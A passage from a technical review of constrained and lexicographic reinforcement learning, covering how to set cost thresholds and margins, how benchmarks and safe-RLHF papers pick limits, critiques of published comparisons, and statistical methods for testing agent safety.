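The threshold must first allow for estimation error. Suppose the company will deploy the courier only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that the average damage is at most 4. The damage per delivery has a standard deviation of about 12 because of the occasional 50. Over 10,000 test deliveries, the standard error is about 0.12, so the measured average must be at least 0.2 below the limit. If the true average were exactly 0.2 below the limit, the courier would fail half the tests. To pass 95% of them, its true average must be about 0.4 below the limit.

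| Test deliveries | Training budget | Reward | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

The reward given up is the margin times the shadow price. Going from 1,000 test deliveries to 10,000 allows a smaller margin, which adds 1.4 to the reward on every later delivery.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a margin into the training of language models. The model must satisfy

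average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

where K shrinks as the number of samples grows. They make K larger than a single test would need, because training checks many candidate models against the same data and some will look safe by luck. The finished model then faces a separate test on prompts set aside for the purpose. If the upper confidence bound on its cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

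In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model, meaning one whose average score from the cost model is too high. This barely supports the claim, since a method that failed 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all 30 trials. In a single run at each of five limits from 0 to −12, the method met all five, while an earlier method without the margin missed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the training data.

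Changed conditions need a separate margin, because more samples from the old conditions don't help. The designer can list plausible changes and calculate the policy's expected cost under each. During the roadworks, a courier who takes Fast with probability f and Slow otherwise has an expected cost of 3 + 2f. Keeping this within 4 requires f ≤ 1/2, and the policy with f = 1/2 has an expected cost of 3 on a usual day. A training budget of 3 therefore covers the roadworks, but it lowers the reward by 2. On ice, even Slow has a cost of 6, so no margin is enough and the company needs a plan for ice instead.

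LARA applies the margin to the shadow price λ instead of the budget. It re-estimates λ on 10,000 resampled versions of its calibration data and uses a value near the top of the range. This may be why its average costs in the table above are slightly below budget. The approach works when cost falls smoothly as the price rises, but the courier's cost doesn't fall smoothly.

If the limit also applies during training, the margin must hold from the start. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a method that stayed within its limits throughout training with one that adjusts multipliers. The second method repeatedly crossed the limits but ended closer to the best possible reward.

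The designer should record both the real limit and the threshold, because a later engineer may otherwise mistake the threshold of 3.6 for the limit and subtract a second margin from it. The designer should also judge the finished agent by the real limit.

### Set several thresholds together

When there are several limits, the useful range of one depends on the others. If the courier has a damage budget of 4, a noise budget has an effect from 1 to 4. Reducing the damage budget to 2 raises the lower end of that range to 3, as in the earlier example. If damage has priority, the designer should set its budget first and then find the range for noise.

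Each limit also has its own shadow price. With a damage budget d and a noise budget n, both binding, the courier's best reward is

2d + n − 4.

At d = 4 and n = 3 this gives 7. An extra unit of damage budget is worth 2 and an extra unit of noise budget is worth 1. A designer who can relax only one limit can compare what each choice would bring, provided people are willing to compare the two harms.

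Requirements that are easy to learn separately can be hard to learn together. Roy and colleagues' agent handled each of five requirements on its own, but when it had to meet all five at once, it did so and stopped making progress on its task. They solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. In a lexicographic objective, such a performance threshold should rank below the safety thresholds, or the agent may sacrifice safety to reach 99%.

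The number of thresholds grows further when there are several agents. Tercan and Prabhu report that Hayes and colleagues encountered this problem when applying thresholded Q-learning to several agents with several objectives, and that they proposed a heuristic that sets the thresholds dynamically. This saves a lot of manual work, but a threshold that changes with what the agents achieve has the same weakness as slack. A simple safeguard is to let the heuristic adjust performance targets freely but never raise a safety budget above the level the designer set at the start.

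### Where benchmarks get their limits

Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, are widely used sets of simulated robot tasks, and the usual cost limit is 25 per episode. When a task assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, this limit allows the robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode. The limit is a convention for comparing algorithms and doesn't correspond to any agreed level of acceptable harm.

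The same limit is also much stricter on some tasks than on others. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an algorithm that ignores cost reached 1.8 times the limit on one navigation task, 7.6 times on another and 37 times on a running task. To comply, the first agent has to cut its cost by 45% and the last by 97%. These figures show only the cost when the agent ignores it, and the lowest achievable cost and the reward available near it may differ just as much between tasks.

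*CRAX* describes its adjustable safety bound as a way to change the difficulty of a task. This suits a benchmark, which is meant to pose an interesting problem. If the same number were copied into a real system, its safety threshold would be a value chosen for difficulty rather than one based on a safety requirement.

### Thresholds for language models

Much of this work builds on *Safe RLHF* (2023), which uses human judgments of harm to train a cost model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Zero is therefore meant to separate harmful from harmless for a single response, but the limit applies to the average score across responses. A language model with half its responses at +5 and the rest at −5 meets an average limit of 0, even though half its responses are scored as harmful.

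The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Over the three rounds, the share of responses that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Other things changed, including the addition of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the lower limit alone.

Later papers have chosen their numbers in different ways.

- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) sets the threshold to zero "without loss of generality". This is correct as algebra, since subtracting d from every cost turns any limit into zero, but someone still has to choose d.
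- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5 among its training settings. It uses a different cost model, so these can't be compared with −3.
- *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes d as "a user-specified safety threshold".
- LARA uses −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Llama model's average cost was already low before any safety constraint.

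LARA's thresholds are absolute values, but they are chosen much like slack, starting from what each model can attain. The two thresholds don't indicate which model would do less harm. LARA's cost model, like the one in the 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, learns only from comparisons between pairs of responses. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged, so training doesn't determine where zero lies. The 2025 paper nevertheless treats scores above zero as harmful.

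Outsiders could judge a limit stated as a share of responses, such as ten harmful ones per thousand. To convert that limit into a cost model score, the designer could have people label a sample of responses and find which average score corresponds to that share. The cost model alone is too inaccurate to measure such low rates. The final cost models in *Safe RLHF* classified about 86% of responses correctly. If such a model is wrong equally often on harmful and harmless responses, it would classify almost 15% of a language model's responses as harmful when the true rate is 1%.

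### How a sound procedure can still fail

*The agent's cost tends to rise to the threshold.* Neither formulation gives the agent a reason to keep its cost lower than the threshold requires, so wherever more cost brings more reward, the agent incurs as much as it is allowed. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), two methods trained agents on four Safety Gym tasks, and all eight average costs ended between 22.7 and 26, close to the usual limit of 25. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, describes a phase of training in which the cost stays near the threshold while the model seeks more reward. A designer should therefore set the threshold at a level the company would accept as normal, because a designer who sets it at the worst level the company could survive should expect that level every day.

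*The recorded cost misses the real harm.* Suppose the insurer settles every disaster directly, so the company's records show only minor damage. Fast then has a recorded cost of 0, and lowering the threshold, even to 0, would not keep the courier off it.

The LARA experiments may show such a gap. Raising λ improved the cost model's scores for the chosen responses, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of the same responses hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models). They may be right, but the same judge's harmlessness ratings improved steadily when they used λ with a different way of generating text. Some of the measured reduction in cost may therefore reflect the cost model's biases more than a reduction in harm. Human ratings of a few hundred responses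 at each λ would help to settle this.

*Someone tunes the threshold until the reward looks good.* Raising the budget never lowers the best reward, so a search guided by reward can only push the budget upwards. If a manager wants the courier to earn 9, the budget has to rise from 4 to 4.5, even though nobody has argued against the reason for choosing 4. The threshold still looks like a safety limit, but it now has the same role as a hand-tuned penalty. The reward-budget curve makes this more tempting because it shows exactly how much reward each increase would gain. The designer should therefore record the largest acceptable cost before tracing the curve, and anyone who later wants to raise it should have to give a reason that concerns the harm.

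## What trained agents show, and how to test one

After choosing a limit, the designer has to train an agent and check that it complies. Several papers report that their lexicographic methods do better than constrained or weighted ones. These results need careful interpretation, because exact solutions to the same feasible problem earn the same reward under the lexicographic and constrained formulations. If two trained agents earn different rewards, either they were trained on different problems or at least one optimiser didn't find an exact solution.

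### Strict agents against agents with a limit

In the best-known comparison, Skalse and colleagues (2022) trained each algorithm ten times in each of three simulated environments. Their own algorithms all used the strict objective. LDQN learns the value of each action, while LA2C and LPPO adjust the policy directly.

The three constrained algorithms were each trained with a different constraint. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) was given a limit on cost, AproPO was given bounds on both reward and cost, and VaR_AC was given a limit on the probability that cost exceeds a set level. The six algorithms were therefore trained on four different problems.

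| Environment | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: raise a pole on a cart without leaving a safe zone | Low for all but VaR_AC | Among the safer agents, LDQN first, then RCPO and AproPO, then LA2C and LPPO |
| GridNav: reach a goal and avoid unsafe squares | LDQN lowest, AproPO high, the rest similar | LA2C and LPPO highest, VaR_AC fairly high, RCPO and AproPO low, LDQN none |
| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | About the same as a random agent's for all | LA2C and RCPO highest |

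In CartSafe, LA2C and LPPO earned less reward than RCPO because they reduced cost further. A strict lexicographic objective ranks any reduction in cost above any gain in reward, so their lower reward is not a fault.

In GridNav, LDQN was the safest agent but never earned any reward, while LA2C and LPPO earned the most. All three have the same objective, so the objective can't explain the difference. In Intersection, no algorithm learned to avoid collisions, so the results can't show how well any of them keeps an agent safe once it has learned to avoid them.

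Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms generally compare favourably with the state of the art. The experiments support the claim that strict lexicographic agents can be trained in such environments, but they don't show which formulation a designer with a fixed budget should use, because none of the lexicographic agents had a budget.

### LexiSafe is partly a constrained method

Yang and colleagues compared their algorithm, LexiSafe, with five others that also learn from recorded data. It trains one policy network in two phases, with the help of other networks that estimate future cost and future reward. Each round of training has four steps:

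1. Update the cost and reward estimates from the recorded data.
2. Train the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to less cost than usual.
3. Update a Lagrange multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a step size.
4. Train the same policy to copy recorded actions again, now with weights exp(A_r − λA_c).

Here A_r and A_c are an action's extra reward and extra cost compared with the usual action in that state. The last two steps are a standard way to solve a CMDP, so the experiments compare other methods with a constrained method plus an added safety phase.

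Yang and colleagues suggest estimating C from a random batch of the recorded data, but those costs come from the policy that collected the data. If that policy was over budget, the multiplier λ can keep rising even after the new policy is within budget.

One theorem bounds the cost of the policy at the end of the safety phase, and another bounds the reward lost by the policy at the end of the reward phase. Neither bounds the cost of the final policy, so its safety has to be established by testing.

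For each of 12 tasks, Yang and colleagues trained five agents and ran 250 test episodes in total. They divided cost by the budget, so an average below 1 counts as safe, and rescaled reward to make scores roughly comparable between tasks. The averages below are recalculated from the results for individual tasks.

| Method | Tasks within budget | Safety Gymnasium, 5 tasks: reward, cost | Bullet Safety Gym, 7 tasks: reward, cost |
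|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 9 of 12 | 0.70, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.83 |
| COptiDICE | 4 of 12 | 0.51, 2.62 | 0.53, 2.32 |
| CPQ | 7 of 12 | −0.08, 1.14 | 0.33, 0.78 |
| FISOR | 12 of 12 | 0.46, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 12 of 12 | 0.77, 0.14 | 0.54, 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.79, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.50 |

The paper prints average costs of 0.14 and 0.94 for BC-Safe, but its own rows average 0.52 and 0.83. Even a correct average over tasks can be misleading. CPQ's average cost over all 12 tasks is 0.93, although it went over budget on five of them.

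FISOR enforces hard constraints, so it solved a stricter problem than LexiSafe. On all 12 tasks, FISOR had lower cost and LexiSafe had higher reward. A strict lexicographic ranking with cost first would therefore put FISOR ahead on every task, while thresholding cost at the benchmark's budget would reverse that order.

LSPC-O is more competitive with LexiSafe. Over the 12 tasks, its average reward was 0.63, against 0.69 for LexiSafe, and it used about a third as much of the cost budget. Two tasks account for almost three-quarters of the difference in reward. The results table has no confidence intervals, which matters most when a method's cost is close to the limit, as LexiSafe's was on one swimming task, at 0.92.

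A second experiment used a driving simulator with separate costs for crashes and speeding. Whichever cost had priority fell first, and both ended within budget. The baseline used the same learning method but maximised a weighted sum, reward − speed cost − w × crash cost, with w set to 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and raising w didn't reliably reduce crashes.

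This is evidence against fixed penalties, but not against CMDPs, because the baseline had no budget and no adjustable multiplier. The sweep also kept the weight on speeding at 1. To find out what the lexicographic part contributes, Yang and colleagues could remove the safety phase and keep the multiplier.

### The same objective with a different optimiser

Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm, LPA, trains a policy for the thresholded objective by projecting gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. LPA follows the gradient of the most important objective still below its threshold. If doing so would harm a more important objective, LPA turns the direction until it lies within a cone around the more important objective's gradient.

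The simplest cone contains every direction within 90° of the gradient, but a step of finite length along the edge of this cone can lower the objective. Suppose safety is −(x² + y²) and the policy is at x = 1, y = 0, where safety is −1. A step of 0.1 at right angles to the gradient lowers safety to −1.01. LPA therefore narrows the cone by an angle Δ, which the designer chooses.

Tercan and Prabhu tested LPA in two mazes, training ten agents per maze, each with a different random seed. In the first maze, avoiding bad tiles took priority over speed, and seven of the ten agents succeeded in at least 90% of 100 episodes. In the second, reaching the goal took priority over avoiding bad tiles, and four of the ten agents met that standard. With so few agents, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of training runs that meet it are wide, at 35% to 93% for the first maze and 12% to 74% for the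 second.

Neither maze experiment included a constrained method. Tercan and Prabhu explain that CMDP methods can't rank constraints by importance. But each maze had only one objective with a threshold, so if the threshold was feasible, a CMDP with the matching limit would have been the same problem.

Their third test shows how much the optimiser matters. The agent had to walk down a tree with 32 leaves to the one fruit whose six nutrients suited the user's thresholds. With the same objective, it failed when Δ = 0 and succeeded with a suitable Δ. Thresholded Q-learning also failed.

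Qiu and colleagues found something similar with LPPG-PPO, which also projects gradients. By default, each update works on the k most important subtasks, with k chosen at random, which they call subproblem exploration. They also trained a version without it. In the two-goal navigation task, the agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle, reach a first goal and then a second, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten seeds after a million steps.

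| Algorithm | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-PPO without subproblem exploration | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-PPO | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Without subproblem exploration, the agent did better on the second goal than on the first, which reverses the stated priority. The objective hadn't changed, so the optimiser caused the reversal.

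Qiu and colleagues count only the full version as completing all four subtasks. But a strict ranking of these averages would put that version last, because staying on the map has top priority and its score of 96 there is the lowest. They attribute such shortfalls to leftover exploration noise and treat the subtask as complete. This is reasonable, but it applies a threshold to a method presented as not needing one.

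They also trained a simulated humanoid to put staying upright first, moving forward second and saving energy third. LPPG-PPO scored lower on staying upright than an ordinary agent trained on a weighted sum of the three (543 against 571), but higher on moving forward (108 against 62). With five seeds, the difference in staying upright is within the noise. This experiment also did not include an agent with a budget.

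Constrained methods are just as sensitive. In one task from *CRAX*, three constrained algorithms earned rewards of between 25 and 34 when the limit on the size of each policy update was 0.3, and about 81 when it was 0.1. At the lower limit, they overtook a fourth algorithm. A paper that tuned this limit only for its own method could report a large advantage that had nothing to do with the objective.

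### What remains when planning is exact

Miura and colleagues gave the planner a complete model of each problem to avoid errors from learning. They compared CM-Map, which finds the exact slack solution, with LVI, which applies a slack to each decision.

One of the problems was RaceTrack, a simulated car race with three tracks. The first objective was to finish quickly, the second was to change speed as little as possible, and the third was to avoid unsafe locations. The experiment therefore tests slack and provides little evidence about putting safety first.

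On one track, LVI failed to give up any time to improve the other two costs, though the results were not very different. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar costs, but LVI's costs fluctuated more as the slack increased. In the search-and-rescue problem, LVI's costs jumped while the exact solution changed gradually. We would expect this from the earlier sections, because LVI considers only deterministic policies and can't share slack between states.

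The two methods used the same slack values but were solving different problems, because a slack applied to the whole trip is tighter than the same slack applied at every decision.

Miura and colleagues also solved the exact problem with four different solvers, which all found the same costs but took different amounts of time. On one track with small slacks, the slowest took 362 seconds and the fastest 23. The choice of solver therefore affects how long the computation takes with an exact planner, but with a neural network it can also determine whether the agent is safe.

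A fair test of the two formulations would use the same cost, feasible budget and network for both, and give each method the same number of tuning runs. It would then repeat the comparison with a second optimiser. If the better method changes with the optimiser, the objective didn't cause the difference. A budget that no policy can meet needs a separate experiment, because the objectives differ in that case.

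### Test the agent that will run

The designer should test the agent in the form that will run and from the starts it will meet, whichever method produced it. The earlier policy that costs 2 from one start and 6 from another averages 4 if both are equally likely, but 5 if three-quarters of real episodes begin at the second. The designer should also report the cost from each start separately, especially if the agent was trained with a method like the one in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which is meant to satisfy the limit from every start.

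The test must also keep the policy's randomness, because removing it can push the cost over budget. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) evaluates some of its agents with deterministic actions, which is appropriate only if those agents will also act deterministically when deployed.

The final test also needs new episodes. Training produces many saved versions of an agent, called checkpoints, and the designer usually picks the best. If 20 checkpoints each go over the limit in 10% of episodes, and each is tried for ten episodes, about seven will stay within the limit in all ten by luck. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten-episode trials only to choose a checkpoint for each seed, then runs each chosen agent for 1,000 episodes.

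### Report the average, the violations and the worst cases

A test report needs at least three figures: the mean cost with a confidence interval, the share of episodes over the limit and a measure of the worst episodes. On a driving task in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier had a mean cost of 36.1. It exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%. Neither the mean nor the violation rate would show that almost two-thirds of its violations were this severe.

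To describe the worst cases, the designer can report the average of the worst tenth, as Tetteh and Fleming do, and the highest cost. The highest cost tends to rise with the number of episodes, so the designer should always report the two together.

Rare disasters make the mean hard to measure. After 300 deliveries under the courier's best policy at d = 4, the 95% interval is roughly the measured mean plus or minus 1.5, so a courier who really averages 5 could easily appear to comply.

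Which figure decides the outcome depends on the limit the designer chose.

| Limit | The agent passes if |
|---|---|
| Average | The upper confidence bound on mean cost is at most d |
| Probability | The upper confidence bound on the share of episodes over d is at most ε |
| Every episode | No test episode exceeds d, and a separate argument rules out the rest |
| Every state | The upper bound on future cost is within the limit from each state tested |

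No finite test can show that a violation is impossible, so the third row needs a separate argument. If the limit must hold in every state, the designer should also start test episodes from difficult states that the agent can reach.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent goes over the limit in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in n episodes is

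(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 this gives p = 0.0099, so if an agent has no violations in 300 episodes, its violation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. 3/n is a good approximation of p.

| Episodes with no violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
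| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The designer must fix the number of episodes in advance. If a violation occurs in a 300-episode test, running a few more clean episodes doesn't restore the 1% bound. A test that allows one violation needs 473 episodes to give that bound, and one that allows two needs 628.

An agent needs to be much safer than the bound to pass reliably. With a true violation rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of having no violations in 300 episodes. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. This is another reason to train with a margin.

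A test with no violations is also weak evidence about the average cost if a single violation could do enormous damage. Suppose one delivery in 200 causes damage of 1,000 and the others cause none. The true average is 5, but 22% of 300-delivery tests would record an average of 0, with no variation from which to calculate a confidence interval. If the designer knows the largest possible cost M, a violation rate of up to 1% can add up to 0.01M to the average. For M = 1,000 that is 10, so 300 episodes without a violation can't show that the average is at most 4.

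These calculations apply only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred deliveries on the same dry afternoon are not 300 independent samples of a year's deliveries, and they provide no evidence about deliveries in icy conditions.

### Repeat the training

Many episodes with one agent show how safe that agent is. To find out whether the training method reliably produces safe agents, the designer has to repeat the training with different seeds. If five seeds all produce safe agents, the same formula with n = 5 gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of unsafe agents in future runs. If ten seeds all do, the bound is still 26%.

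*CRAX* measured how quickly uncertainty about the final score falls with more seeds, using 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds.

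Pooling episodes from several agents can hide an unsafe agent. If nine agents never exceed the limit and a tenth exceeds it in 10% of episodes, the pooled violation rate is only 1%. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* therefore also reports the lowest safety rate of any seed, which would be 90% in this example.

Pooling can also exaggerate an improvement. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* compared the standard algorithm with a version that adds signals from a model that interprets images and text. Over 1,200 pooled episodes each, the new version had a slightly lower mean cost (34.7 against 36.1) and violation rate (19.8% against 20.8%). But when agents were paired by seed and training time, the new version had the lower mean cost in only four of the six pairs. When comparing two methods, the designer should also use the same starting states for both where the simulator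 allows it. Otherwise, one agent may look safer only because it had easier starts.
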